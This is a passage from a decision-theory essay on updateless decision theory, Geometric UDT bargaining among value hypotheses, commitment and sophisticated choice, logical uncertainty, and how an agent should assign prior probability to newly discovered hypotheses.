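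Demski summed up Geometric UDT as "better according to your true values, whatever they are". This is true compared with the updateful policy, but not compared with always making rainbows. If people value rainbows, the bargain yields 100, while always making rainbows yields 200. The bargain is better only if they value puppies, in which case it yields 90 instead of 0. Someone who prefers the bargain must therefore care more about avoiding the worst case than getting the highest average. That preference needs further argument, because the utilities were already supposed to reflect how much each outcome matters. cousin_it's objection still holds for anyone who doesn't share that attitude to risk.

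Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same attitude to risk in their own model. Maximising the weighted product is equivalent to maximising the expected logarithm of the gains:

Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × log(gain under Hᵢ).

Logarithms rise ever more slowly, so the rule favours moderate gains under every theory over a large gain under one. A donor torn between relieving poverty and helping animals might therefore split the budget. But the gains in the formula are averages over ordinary chance, so the rule rates tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to one cause just as highly. Few donors who like to split would accept the coin toss, so the rule doesn't seem to explain their preference. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximising expected value, though they don't think the matter is clear-cut.

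### Losses, opposites and divisions

Taken literally, the formula can favor a policy that is much worse than the fallback under both hypotheses, because two losses multiply to a positive number. Suppose the AI in the illustration makes neither puppies nor rainbows. It falls short of the fallback by 100 under one hypothesis and 90 under the other, and (−100) × (−90) = 9,000, which ties with the best trade. In the case without gains from trade, making nothing would win, because the fallback scores zero. A commenter who noticed this problem added that one can easily assume it away. Standard bargaining theory does so by considering only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point for every party, and the tables above apply the same restriction.

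The same commenter worried that gains below 1 would give improbable hypotheses too much weight, since raising a fraction to a small exponent makes it larger. This is harmless, because changing the unit in which the agent measures a hypothesis's gains doesn't change how it ranks policies.

Demski describes a more serious problem, which arises when two hypotheses are exact opposites. We can add two such hypotheses to the illustration, one that people want as many statues as possible and one that they want as few as possible. Any change in the number of statues is a loss under one of them, so the AI must leave the number alone. The gains from trading puppies for rainbows are now 100, 90, 0 and 0, and their product is zero. The fallback's product is also zero, so the rule ranks the two equally, although the trade is better under two hypotheses and no worse under the others.

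The problem has a simple fix when there is only one pair of opposites. Bargaining theorists usually assume that some agreement benefits everyone. The agent could meet that assumption by leaving out of the product any hypothesis under which no allowed policy gains anything, while still refusing to make things worse under it. But if the hypotheses are so varied that every one has an opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback under some hypotheses is worse under others. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, and suggests a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, large enough to contain the true human values with very high probability. The policy would then have to be Pareto-optimal only for the coalition. Demski has not said how an agent should choose the coalition's members.

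The outcome also depends on how the agent divides its prior. If it splits the rainbow hypothesis into three copies that differ only in some irrelevant detail, the unweighted product includes the rainbow gain three times. In the illustration with gains from trade, this moves the best bargain from (200, 180) to (212.5, 157.5). The weighted rule avoids this because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, the exponents of identical copies add up. Three copies with a probability of 1/6 each therefore have the same effect as one hypothesis with a probability of 1/2.

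Weighting the hypotheses doesn't help when one is split into parts that differ, as Omega's coin shows. With stakes of $10 and $100, the updateful fallback is to refuse to pay. If one hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying gains an average of $45, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent must refuse, because paying loses $10 under heads. With only one hypothesis, the rule is the same as UDT 1.1. If every possible world is a separate hypothesis, the agent departs from the updateful policy only where no world loses by it. How updateless the agent is therefore depends on how possible worlds are grouped into hypotheses, and the proposal has no rule for grouping them.

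Demski thinks that everything in the proposal also applies to uncertainty about the correct prior. This suggests treating each hypothesis as one candidate for the correct prior, with ordinary chance events such as coin tosses modelled within each candidate. The agent would then pay Omega. But it would have to distinguish chance from doubt about its prior, which is easy for coins and much harder for something like Lizard World.

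The result also depends on whether the agent bargains over decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and who must also give money either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She finds two moral theories plausible. The donation matters more under one, and the choice about killing matters more under the other. If she bargains over each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for each, and the average result is worth 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, she lets the two die and gives to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories.

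The trade between rainbow world and puppy world likewise requires the AI to make its decisions for both worlds at once. If it considered rainbow world alone, it would refuse to make puppies there, because doing so is a loss under the rainbow hypothesis. An agent that chooses its whole policy in a single calculation can find such trades, but a realistic agent has to make many of its decisions separately.

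### When a new hypothesis joins the bargain

The formula covers a fixed list of hypotheses. The obvious way to extend it to an open-minded agent is to repeat the bargain from the beginning whenever the agent thinks of a new hypothesis. The agent would then keep to the new policy as far as its earlier actions allow.

Adding a hypothesis to the bargain can redistribute value among the old ones in surprising ways. Suppose an AI has 60 units of water and 60 of land, and makes nothing if there is no agreement. A unit of rainbows takes one unit of water, and a unit of puppies takes one of water and one of land. If the AI's two hypotheses are that people value rainbows and that people value puppies, Nash's solution gives 30 units of each. The AI then thinks of a third possibility, that people value statues, which take one unit of land each. Nash's solution becomes 40 rainbows, 20 puppies and 40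 statues. The AI makes 10 fewer puppies because statues also need land, and it uses the freed water to make 10 more rainbows.

William Thomson, in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population* (1983), proposed a condition that rules this out: if a newcomer requires sacrifices, everybody should contribute. He proved that, given four more familiar conditions, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies it. This rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get. In the example, each party could get at most 60 units, so the rule gives 30 of each, which leaves the old bargain unchanged and puts the statues on the spare land.

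One weakness of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is that fixing some parties' shares can change what it gives the rest. If the AI fixes the statues at 30 and applies the rule again to the other two, rainbows could reach 60 and puppies only 30, so the rule gives 40 rainbows and 20 puppies instead of 30 each. Nash's solution is stable, meaning that this never happens. Lensberg proved that it is the only stable solution that also wastes nothing, ignores the parties' names and doesn't depend on their units. No rule that meets the conditions common to the two theorems can both share the burden of newcomers and be stable, so an agent that expects new hypotheses has to choose between these properties.

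The guaranteed minimum creates a further difficulty, which changing the bargaining solution would not remove. Suppose the agent has settled on paying Omega and then thinks of No-mega, who gives $100 to agents that would refuse. The updateful fallback is to refuse, which earns $100 under the new hypothesis, and a policy of paying would lose that $100. Unless the agent can make up the loss elsewhere, it must now refuse Omega, even if it gives No-mega a probability of one in a million. An open-minded agent that simply averaged would refuse only if that probability were above 9/29. The exponents make no difference, because the ban on losses applies to every hypothesis regardless of its probability.

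Lizard World benefits in the same way, since its inhabitants also reward the updateful policy. Under the bargain, any reward from the lizards stops the agent from paying Omega, however improbable Lizard World is. The guaranteed minimum protects the agent against strange hypotheses that would reward it for departing from the updateful policy, but it also lets any hypothesis that rewards the updateful policy veto a departure. A winning coalition could exclude both No-mega and the lizards, but only if the agent could judge that a hypothesis it had just thought of was too improbable to include.

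## Updating on evidence and making commitments only where they pay

An agent that updates on everything it learns soon stops worrying about Lizard World, but it also refuses to pay Omega. Some people who favour updating think the refusal is correct, because nothing the agent does now can get it the $100. Others add that an agent can get the gains from commitment by actually committing itself when it expects to profit from doing so.

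### Planning by foreseeing one's own choices

A person has a dynamic choice problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term, when each choice in a series seems to serve her concerns but the series as a whole does not. *Sophisticated present bias*, a text on behavioural economics, gives an example. A person can have $100 next week or $110 in two weeks. She multiplies any delayed sum by 0.95, and by another 0.95 for each week she has to wait. Today the $100 is worth $90.25 to her and the $110 is worth $94.31, so she prefers the $110. A week later she could have the $100 at once, while the $110 is worth only $99.28 to her, so she will switch to the $100 if she is free to change her mind.

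Naive and resolute planners both choose the $110, but only the resolute planner sticks to it. A sophisticated planner first works out what she will do at the last decision, treats that as fixed, and then considers the decision before it. She sees that she would end up taking the $100, so she plans to take it. She never breaks a plan, but she would pay up to $4.06 today for a way to bind herself to wait. Few people seem to plan like this. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute.

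Before Omega tosses the coin, a sophisticated updateful agent knows and accepts that it will refuse to pay on heads, so it expects to receive nothing on tails. It should be willing to spend up to $45 on a contract that binds it to pay. An updateless agent resembles a resolute planner, except that it also keeps to plans it never made, so it pays Omega even if it first hears of the game after the coin has landed.

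Sophisticated choice assumes separability, the principle that what it is rational to do from now on depends only on what can still happen. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, rejects this assumption in favour of "wise choice", which lets the rational act depend on what the agent has done or might have done earlier. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay Omega must also reject separability, because the reward lies in a branch that can no longer happen. But Rabinowicz was writing about agents whose preferences violate the axioms of expected utility, which gives them a reason to reject separability that an ordinary updateful agent lacks.

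Dai objected that a sophisticated agent would, before the toss, replace itself with an agent that pays. Philosophers call a decision theory self-recommending if an agent that uses it to choose among decision theories finds it acceptable. Kollin granted that sophisticated choice may fail this test, but questioned how much that matters. Soto had called a theory dynamically stable if agents using it always act as agents using its resolute version would. By that definition an agent is unstable whenever it could gain from a commitment, and Kollin thought this begged the question. A shopkeeper might benefit from a reputation for violence, but she isn't reasoning badly when she declines to hit a shoplifter.

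Still, foresight doesn't guarantee that an updateful agent's choices will be good taken together. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz, 2021) discusses two puzzles from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. In both, causal decision theory appears to lead an agent to make a series of choices that the agent knows is worse for it than another series it could have identified.

### Other ways to get the gains from commitment

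In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz considers a person who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer predicts people well and rarely targets those who would refuse, so under functional decision theory she should refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it, but he admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

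Asking which agents do better doesn't help much, because the answer depends on whether one already thinks demands that never came are relevant. Among agents who receive the demand, those who pay do better. If one also counts the demands that agents never receive, those who would refuse may do better over a lifetime.

Schwarz also points out that an agent can get many of the same benefits by having different values. Suppose Twinky and her clone are under arrest. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, the confessor goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish Twinky who considers only the effects of her act will confess. But suppose she minds her clone's years in prison as much as her own. If the clone stays silent, they serve two years in total if she is silent too and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, they serve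 ten in total either way. Silence is never worse, so she stays silent without any new decision theory. Similarly, a man too proud to pay blackmailers will rarely be blackmailed.

So Schwarz would build an agent that follows causal decision theory and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Transparent Newcomb, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That seems reasonable for people, who are hard to predict, but less so for programs that others can copy and run.

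The essay that reframes these theories as commitment accepts the actions they recommend but not the claim that those actions are rational. Everyone agrees that someone who could bind herself in advance never to pay blackmailers should do so. The essay extends this to a general promise, the "great commitment", to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Suppose a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if the driver predicts that she will pay $1,000 when they reach town. A traveller who has made the great commitment pays once they arrive, even though she would rather keep the money and thinks paying is irrational.

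The author doesn't ultimately prefer this framing but thinks it makes the hard cases easier to accept. One of these, adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill, involves two boxes and a predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the right-hand box will cover the agent's living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box is empty if the predictor expected the agent to take it, and otherwise holds a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The agent can see that the left-hand box holds a bomb. Judged in advance, a policy of taking that box saves hours of cleaning at a 10⁻²⁴ risk of death, and people accept far worse odds when they cross a road. So an agent committed to the policy takes the left-hand box and burns to death. On this reading, the agent is keeping a terrible promise to its past self rather than choosing rationally.

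Unlike a UDT agent, an agent that relies on a commitment makes it at a particular time, and a predictor that studied the agent before then may have had no reason to expect it to pay. The author thinks this hardly matters for humans, because nobody has predicted them closely enough. A more serious difficulty is that an agent that makes the great commitment is updateless from then on, so it must decide what to do about hypotheses it lacked when it committed. An agent that commits case by case largely avoids this problem, but it gains nothing in games it did not anticipate, such as Nesov's original mugging.

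In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai also expresses real uncertainty about whether UDT is on the right track, and lists problems that it exposes without solving. For instance, people seem to care about themselves in particular, and not about everyone exactly like them. Someone about to be copied might want the two copies to share her savings, but after the copying, each copy might want to keep all the money. UDT avoids this conflict only by assuming that agents have no such values.

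Another of Dai's puzzles concerns a population of mostly updateless agents with a few causal ones, paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma once. No agent can tell which kind it is paired with. With Twinky's sentences and 5% causal agents, an updateless agent that stays silent serves 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 years on average, while a causal agent confesses and serves an average of 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 years. The causal agents do better, but the updateless agents are still right to stay silent by their own standard, because if they all confessed they would serve five years each.

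### A mugging decided by a digit of pi

Dai's list also includes the question of how to be updateless about logic. Standard theories of choice assume that an agent knows everything that follows from what it knows. Real agents are uncertain about some of these consequences, which is called logical uncertainty. For example, the definition of pi determines whether its trillionth digit is even, but an agent that hasn't done the calculation can only assign the answer a probability.

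Omega can use such a digit instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. Suppose the agent calculates the digit and finds that it is even. The world in which it would have won is then logically impossible, whereas with a coin that world could have happened.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument that the agent should pay anyway. In its example, an AI too weak to calculate the digit writes a more powerful program to play on its behalf. The AI only has to decide whether the program will pay, which is the same as accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the AI considers both equally likely, the bet is worth $4,950 on average, so it writes a program that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious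 to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) adds that the program should still calculate the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet. The program would therefore need to use its knowledge of the digit for some decisions and not for others.

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* objects that the game isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, Omega has to predict what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but an agent that checks properly will find that it is odd. Omega could imagine that the check malfunctioned, but then it is predicting how the agent behaves when its arithmetic fails. A commenter on Demski's essay suggests instead that in the imagined case where the digit is even, the agent would eventually discover that it is. This requires changing one digit while leaving the rest of mathematics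 intact. That is at least easier to picture than a world with finitely many primes, where much of what the agent knows about numbers would also have to change.

The argument for paying also assumes that the weak AI gives the digit even odds. Logical induction, the theory of logical uncertainty that Demski and Soto worked with, helps explain why it might not. Traditionally, someone's probabilities fail if a bookmaker could sell her a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts but that together are certain to lose her money. This test is too strict under logical uncertainty, since a bookmaker who has calculated more digits can always profit. Logical induction, as Demski and colleagues summarise it, therefore requires only that an agent not be easy to exploit in this way. The agent's probabilities are like market prices for mathematical sentences, with computer programs trading on any mistakes.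 The agent meets the standard if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

This standard barely constrains the early prices, because a finite run of early blunders gives the traders only a finite profit. Suppose an agent's first price for "the digit is even" happens to be 99.9 cents on the dollar. Paying Omega is then worth 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90. An agent that plans by that price forever will always refuse, though it would always pay if the price had happened to be 50 cents. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) uses UDT as an extreme case of the tension between consistency and learning, which this example shows clearly.

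Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes an agent that was meant to be updateless about the results of computations, but was instead updateless about which logical theory it was in. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski uses a logical inductor run for a short time to choose a policy for using the conclusions of one that runs longer. This handles several of the standard puzzles, but Demski saw little prospect of deeper insight from it, and someone still has to choose how long the first inductor runs.

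In work presented in 2023, Soto and Demski added conditions to logical induction to define a version of UDT on top of it. Demski and colleagues later judged that version not very good, and the work did not lead to a tiling theorem. They have since turned to an unpublished idea of Sam Eisenstat's, which would let them treat changes in an inductor's probabilities as ordinary updates on observations. Soto drew a more pessimistic conclusion. An agent that acts on a fact gains by knowing it, but stops coordinating with the versions of itself for which the fact is different. Soto thinks no theory can remove this trade-off, and that the choice of what to update on is a free parameter.

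### Updating on computations but not on observations

Like the reviewer of Demski's essay, a commenter on Soto's essay proposed setting that parameter so that the agent updates on what it calculates but not on what it observes. The commenter's main reason was that this rule never penalises clear thinking. It also preserves cooperation in the kinds of prediction problem that really occur. The agent loses money in muggings based on logic, but the commenter expected those to be rare and thought the agent could prepare for them in other ways, such as building another agent that pays.

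Soto doubted that the line between computing and observing is sharp, citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's attack on the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of experience. The commenter thought the line between computing and observing was clear, because an agent with a prior over universes and a channel for observations can be updateless about whatever comes through the channel and updateful about its own internal calculations.

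That does draw a line, but in a strange place. If the agent reads the digit off the screen of a reliable calculator, that is an observation, so it still pays Omega. If it then does the same calculation in its head, it refuses. Soto conceded that the philosophical difficulty might not matter in practice, and was more worried that other agents would not follow the same rule. If Alice can work out by pure reasoning that a rival will dare, she will swerve, and the rival may be counting on it. Soto also did not think that building another agent was an easy remedy, since Alice would have to decide on it before she had thought much about anything. The commenter accepted losing some value in such cases because they found the alternative, being updateless about logic, a horrifying mess.

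### What each view does with a new hypothesis

Discovering a crazy predictor is much less disruptive for an agent that updates fully. If Alice has made no commitment, she sees the dare, thinks of the new type and swerves, losing 1. She has no earlier plan to stick to, and she doesn't need to ask what prior she should have had before the game.

However, she is no longer perfectly consistent over time. A sophisticated planner has to predict her later choices, and she can't predict choices that will depend on ideas she hasn't had. Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, suggests that this inconsistency need not do much harm. Someone who abandons a failed model for a new one violates the ordinary rule for updating, which exposes her to Dutch books, but Weinstein proves that they will be small if she does this rarely.

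Alice's explicit commitments are different, since the pill that makes her always dare would still bind her when a crazy predictor arrives. Giving her different values has the same drawback. Suppose her designers make her so proud that she loses an extra 9.5 utility if she yields to a dare. She now loses 10.5 by swerving after a dare and 10 by crashing, so normal predictors leave her alone, but she drives straight into the crazy one. An agent that commits only where it helps will regret fewer old plans than an updateless agent, but it will still regret some.

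Updating only on computations comes close to open-minded updatelessness in this case. Alice could have come up with the idea of a crazy predictor just by thinking, so the idea looks like the result of a computation, and she can rebuild her prior to include it. The dare is an observation, so she doesn't condition on it, and she ends up with the same policy as an open-minded agent. It is less clear what she should do with a hypothesis she read in a book, since she learned of it by observation.

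An updateful Alice swerves when dared, however probable she thinks crazy predictors are, so she can put off estimating that probability. But suppose someone offers her the pill before her next game, against a different predictor. The pill is worth taking only if the chance that this predictor is crazy is below 1/10. The dare she has already seen is relevant evidence, but she can't condition on it until she decides what probability she should have given the crazy type before seeing it.

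## What probability a newly discovered hypothesis should get

Once Alice has thought of the crazy predictor, her decision in Chicken depends on the prior probability she assigns to it, which Macé and colleagues take as given. Economists and philosophers have proposed several ways to choose such a probability, mostly without updateless agents in mind. The best-known proposal doesn't fully determine the probability Alice needs.

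### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the probabilities of the old ones should keep the same ratios to each other. If A and B are old possibilities, p is the agent's probability function before the discovery and p′ the one after it, then

p′(A) / p′(B) = p(A) / p(B).

This is ordinary updating run backwards: the old possibilities give up probability in proportion to make room for the new one.

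Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about choice. They treat a state of the world as a list of what each available act would lead to, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine. Discovering a third act instead splits each of the four old states in two. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that the discovery changes neither its attitude to risk nor its preferences between acts that differ only in the old states. An agent that prefers a bet on A to a bet on B must still prefer it afterwards, whatever the stakes, so the ratio of A's probability to B's can't change.

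Suppose Alice knows of two normal models of predictor, an older one with probability 0.9 and a newer one with probability 0.1. She then thinks of the crazy type and gives it probability x. Under reverse Bayesianism, the older model gets 0.9(1 − x) and the newer one 0.1(1 − x), which keeps their ratio at nine to one.

| Share of the crazy type (x) | Older model | Newer model | Value of always daring | Value of swerving at a dare |
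|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −5 | −1 |
| 1/10 | 0.81 | 0.09 | −1 | −1 |
| 1/50 | 0.882 | 0.098 | −0.2 | −1 |

Her choice depends on whether x is above 1/10, and the rule allows any x. The ratio that the rule preserves doesn't affect her choice, because she fares the same under both normal models.

Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict the new hypothesis's probability, but they deny that this is a serious limitation, because the standard theory doesn't supply anyone's prior either. Economists infer a person's prior from her preferences, and they could infer the new hypothesis's probability from Alice's preferences after the discovery in the same way. That is a fair answer for someone who wants to describe Alice's behaviour, but it doesn't help Alice work out what to prefer. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum,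 2021) adds an assumption that restricts the revised probabilities further.

One way to set x is the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility equal probability. But x then depends on how finely Alice divides the normal type, even though the crazy type stays the same. If she counts two types, normal and crazy, x is 1/2 and she swerves. If she counts the two normal models separately, x is 1/3, and the nine-to-one ratio between them is also lost. If she can tell ten normal models apart, x is 1/11 and she dares.

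Another way is to reserve some probability for unknown types at the start and give each newly discovered type a share of it. This avoids counting, but the size of the reserve may already determine what Alice does. If her reserve is 5%, no discovery that draws on it can bring the crazy type up to 10%, so she will dare every time, however open-minded she is about which types exist.

### Discoveries that change the old ratios

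Reverse Bayesianism may not even be right about the ratios. Pettigrew imagines someone who gives probability 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. This person then learns that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals (a German school that wants the state to set firm rules for markets). With no information about how common any of the four positions is, they might reasonably give each 1/4. The probability that Jan is a liberal would then be 1/2, twice the probability that Jan is a conservative, although the two were equal before.

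Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, gives a harder pair of cases. In one, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear singing in the shower and think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. Before this, "the singer is a tenant" and "the singer is Bob" had the same probability. If the ratio between those probabilities must stay the same, the probability that the second tenant is singing must be zero.

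Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, also deny that the rule is a general requirement of rationality. They would apply it to two old possibilities only if the new one is incompatible with both, or if supposing the new one true would leave the ratio between them unchanged. This restricted rule handles the shower example. Bob and the landlord stay equally likely at, say, 0.4 each, the other tenant gets 0.2, and the probability that the singer is a tenant rises to 0.6.

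But the same restriction gives the wrong answer in Mahtani's second case. You are about to see a fair coin tossed, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge there instead. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restriction keeps their ratio at one to one, and giving Stonehenge 0.2 would lower heads to 0.4. Because the coin is fair, heads should stay at 0.5, and the two pictures should share the other 0.5.

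The logical relations are the same in both cases, so no rule based only on those relations can get both right. Mahtani concludes that the answer depends on the attitudes people are already disposed to have towards possibilities they haven't thought of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that the agent first has to work out how the new possibility fits among the old ones before a rule like reverse Bayesianism can distribute the probabilities.

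Alice's choice can depend on how the new hypothesis relates to her old ones. If crazy predictors are a separate kind of opponent, x could be anything. But suppose she realises that a fault in the newer model makes some of those machines dare whatever she does. Crazy predictors are then one way for an old possibility to be true, as in the Stonehenge example, so their probability has to come out of the newer model's 0.1. Even if every machine of that model were faulty, always daring would be worth −1, no worse than swerving.

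In Steele and Stefánsson's example, tonight's film at a cinema might be in French or German, and might be a thriller or a comedy. Someone who thinks German is twice as likely as French would normally still think so after realising that the film could also be a drama. But if they know that dramas at this cinema would nearly always be in French, this realisation should make French more likely relative to German. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth changes how the agent understands the old propositions, including how they relate to one another. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs a discovery affects from those it doesn't.

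### What the usual arguments for updating can establish

Philosophers have good arguments for updating by conditioning when an agent gains evidence. Pettigrew takes six of them and works out what each implies when an agent discovers a new possibility instead. Each argument then supports one of three different norms.

- *Anything Goes* places no constraint on the new probabilities.
- The *Weak Reflection Principle* requires the old probabilities to be a weighted average of those the agent plans to adopt after the different discoveries it might make.
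- *Conservatism* requires the agent to keep its old probabilities when a discovery only divides an old possibility into parts.

The averaging requirement is weak, because it lets Alice plan to lower the older model's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 after one discovery for no reason, provided that she plans to raise it after another. It also doesn't apply to the new hypothesis's probability. Conservatism is stronger, but it rules out the reasonable change of mind about Jan's liberalism. The arguments for conservatism when a discovery divides old possibilities give no constraint when the new hypothesis lies outside those possibilities, as the crazy type does.

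Pettigrew does give one reason not to leave a newly discovered hypothesis at probability zero. Someone who gives 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and zero to the new hypothesis that Jan is a leftist, will pay £1 for each of three bets that return £3 if Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative respectively. She breaks even if Jan is any of these and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist, so she risks a loss with no chance of a gain. This is a reason to give the leftist hypothesis some probability, but it doesn't determine how much.

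Pettigrew himself thinks that a prior has authority over a person only as long as she still sees the world through it, and that awareness growth often ends this. This typically happens when she realises that she would have started with different probabilities if she had known of the new possibility from the beginning. That is very close to the test for open-minded priors. But Pettigrew thinks that no norm determines when a prior loses its authority, and that several new priors may be rational.

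This permissiveness is a bigger problem for Alice than for Pettigrew's reader. If she may rationally set x at 0.09 or 0.11, she may rationally dare or swerve, and the normal predictor will do the opposite. Some philosophers think instead that a person's total evidence fixes exactly one rational probability for everything, such as the least opinionated one compatible with the evidence. An agent that knew how to calculate it would have no problem with new hypotheses, but its designers would first have to choose among several competing versions of this view.

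### Catch-all hypotheses

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson thinks that ordinary Bayesian theory can cope with new hypotheses. On this view, the agent's possibilities always include a catch-all, "something other than what I have thought of". Someone with a wrapped book may have thought only of novels and poetry, but they give some probability to its being neither. When they think of short stories, they divide that catch-all into "short stories" and "something else still". Every discovery divides an old possibility, so the agent never has to replace its set of possibilities with a larger one.

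De Canson uses examples to answer the usual objection that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a hypothesis without knowing its content. If the friend who gave the book loves experimental literature, it probably isn't a novel or a volume of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories her predecessors abandoned has a reason to think that the right theory is one nobody has formulated. A catch-all can even be easier to assess than a named hypothesis, since a person with no training in physics may have heard of supersymmetry and quantum gravity without having any idea how probable either is.

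If this is right, Alice can justify the size of her reserve. If opponents in 15 of her last 100 games behaved in a way she couldn't explain, 15% is a reasonable start. But when she thinks of a particular type, she can't tell from the record how much of the 15% to give it. She could give the crazy type 12% and swerve, or give it 3% and dare, and conditioning has no role in that choice.

### Whether the agent still finds the truth

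For an agent that keeps learning, giving a new hypothesis a badly chosen probability may not matter for long. If an ordinary Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis any positive probability at the start, its forecasts approach the true ones with probability 1. Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism extends this kind of learning to agents that add hypotheses as they learn. In their "silent" version, the agent works only with the hypotheses it has, gives each new one whatever probability it likes and scales down the rest. In the "hybrid" version, it takes the new hypothesis's prior from a catch-all, then recalculates all its probabilities as if that hypothesis had been there from the start, including how well it fits the old data.

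Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether open-minded Bayesian agents still approach the truth once someone has formulated the true hypothesis. They do if only finitely many hypotheses arrive. If new hypotheses never stop arriving, both versions can fail. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the silent agent already has the true hypothesis. If new hypotheses keep arriving that predict tails with certainty on the next toss, and the agent gives each of them 20%, its forecast for tails will keep jumping to at least 20%, although the true probability is 10%.

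The hybrid agent's limited reserve doesn't solve the problem, because someone who invents a hypothesis after seeing the data can make it fit them perfectly. After 20 tosses of a fair coin, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence a probability of about one in a million. A new hypothesis that gives this sequence a probability of 1 needs a prior of only one in a million to end up with a probability of about one half. Even if the agent gives each new hypothesis a smaller prior than the last, it can still lose if the hypotheses arrive late enough to overfit more data.

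Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair keeps the limited reserve but gives new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. The agent treats a new hypothesis as having predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis starts with only the probability assigned to it from the reserve and can gain more only through its later predictions. They prove that this agent's forecasts for the next observation approach the truth once it has discovered the true hypothesis.

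An updateless agent can't count on this guarantee. It holds for agents that condition on what they see next, and Alice doesn't do that when a predictor responds to her whole policy. If she sets x at 1/20 when it should have been 1/2, she won't correct it however many dares she sees. So choosing the right share at the start matters much more to her than to an ordinary learner.

### Separating the idea from the evidence

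With this repair, the agent can use an observation to come up with hypotheses but does not count it as evidence for them. An open-minded Alice has to treat the predictor's dare the same way.

Even an updateful agent has a reason to set a new hypothesis's prior without using the evidence it will update on. Suppose an observation is nine times as likely under the new hypothesis as under the old ones, and the right prior for the new hypothesis is 1/10. Updating once raises its probability to 1/2. If the agent instead sets the prior at 1/2 because of the observation and then updates on it, the probability rises to 9/10, and the agent has counted the same evidence twice.

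If Alice computes x strictly from the content of the hypothesis, such as its simplicity, the dare can't affect the result. A reserve that she fixed before the game also helps, because it limits how much a vivid experience can raise x.

It is harder to keep the observation from affecting which hypotheses Alice lists. Having seen a dare, she looks for explanations of dares. She may think of three kinds of predictor: one that dares by mistake, one that misjudges her, and one that likes crashing. With the normal type, that makes four hypotheses, so indifference gives three quarters of her prior to predictors that dare whatever her policy is. If she had also tried to explain a swerve that never happened, she might have thought of three kinds of predictor that always swerve, and the share of the daring types would be 3/7. She hasn't conditioned on anything in either case, but the dare has still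 affected her prior by influencing which hypotheses she thought of.

She could try to correct for this by also inventing hypotheses to fit the observations she didn't make. That seems sensible, but it takes a lot of work, and she can't tell when she has done enough. A prior based on simplicity depends less on which hypotheses are listed than indifference does, since adding a complicated hypothesis barely changes the probabilities of the others. Even so, the separation looks only partly achievable, because an agent can avoid scoring a hypothesis by the observation that suggested it but has no obvious way to find out which hypotheses it would have had without that observation.

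The agent also shouldn't ignore everything about the discovery. If thinking of faulty machines makes Alice realise that she had misjudged the newer model, she should include that in the revised prior, because she could have worked it out before the game. She has to exclude only what she learned from the predictor's move, though in practice one thought may contain both kinds of information.

### Agents that suspect they have missed something

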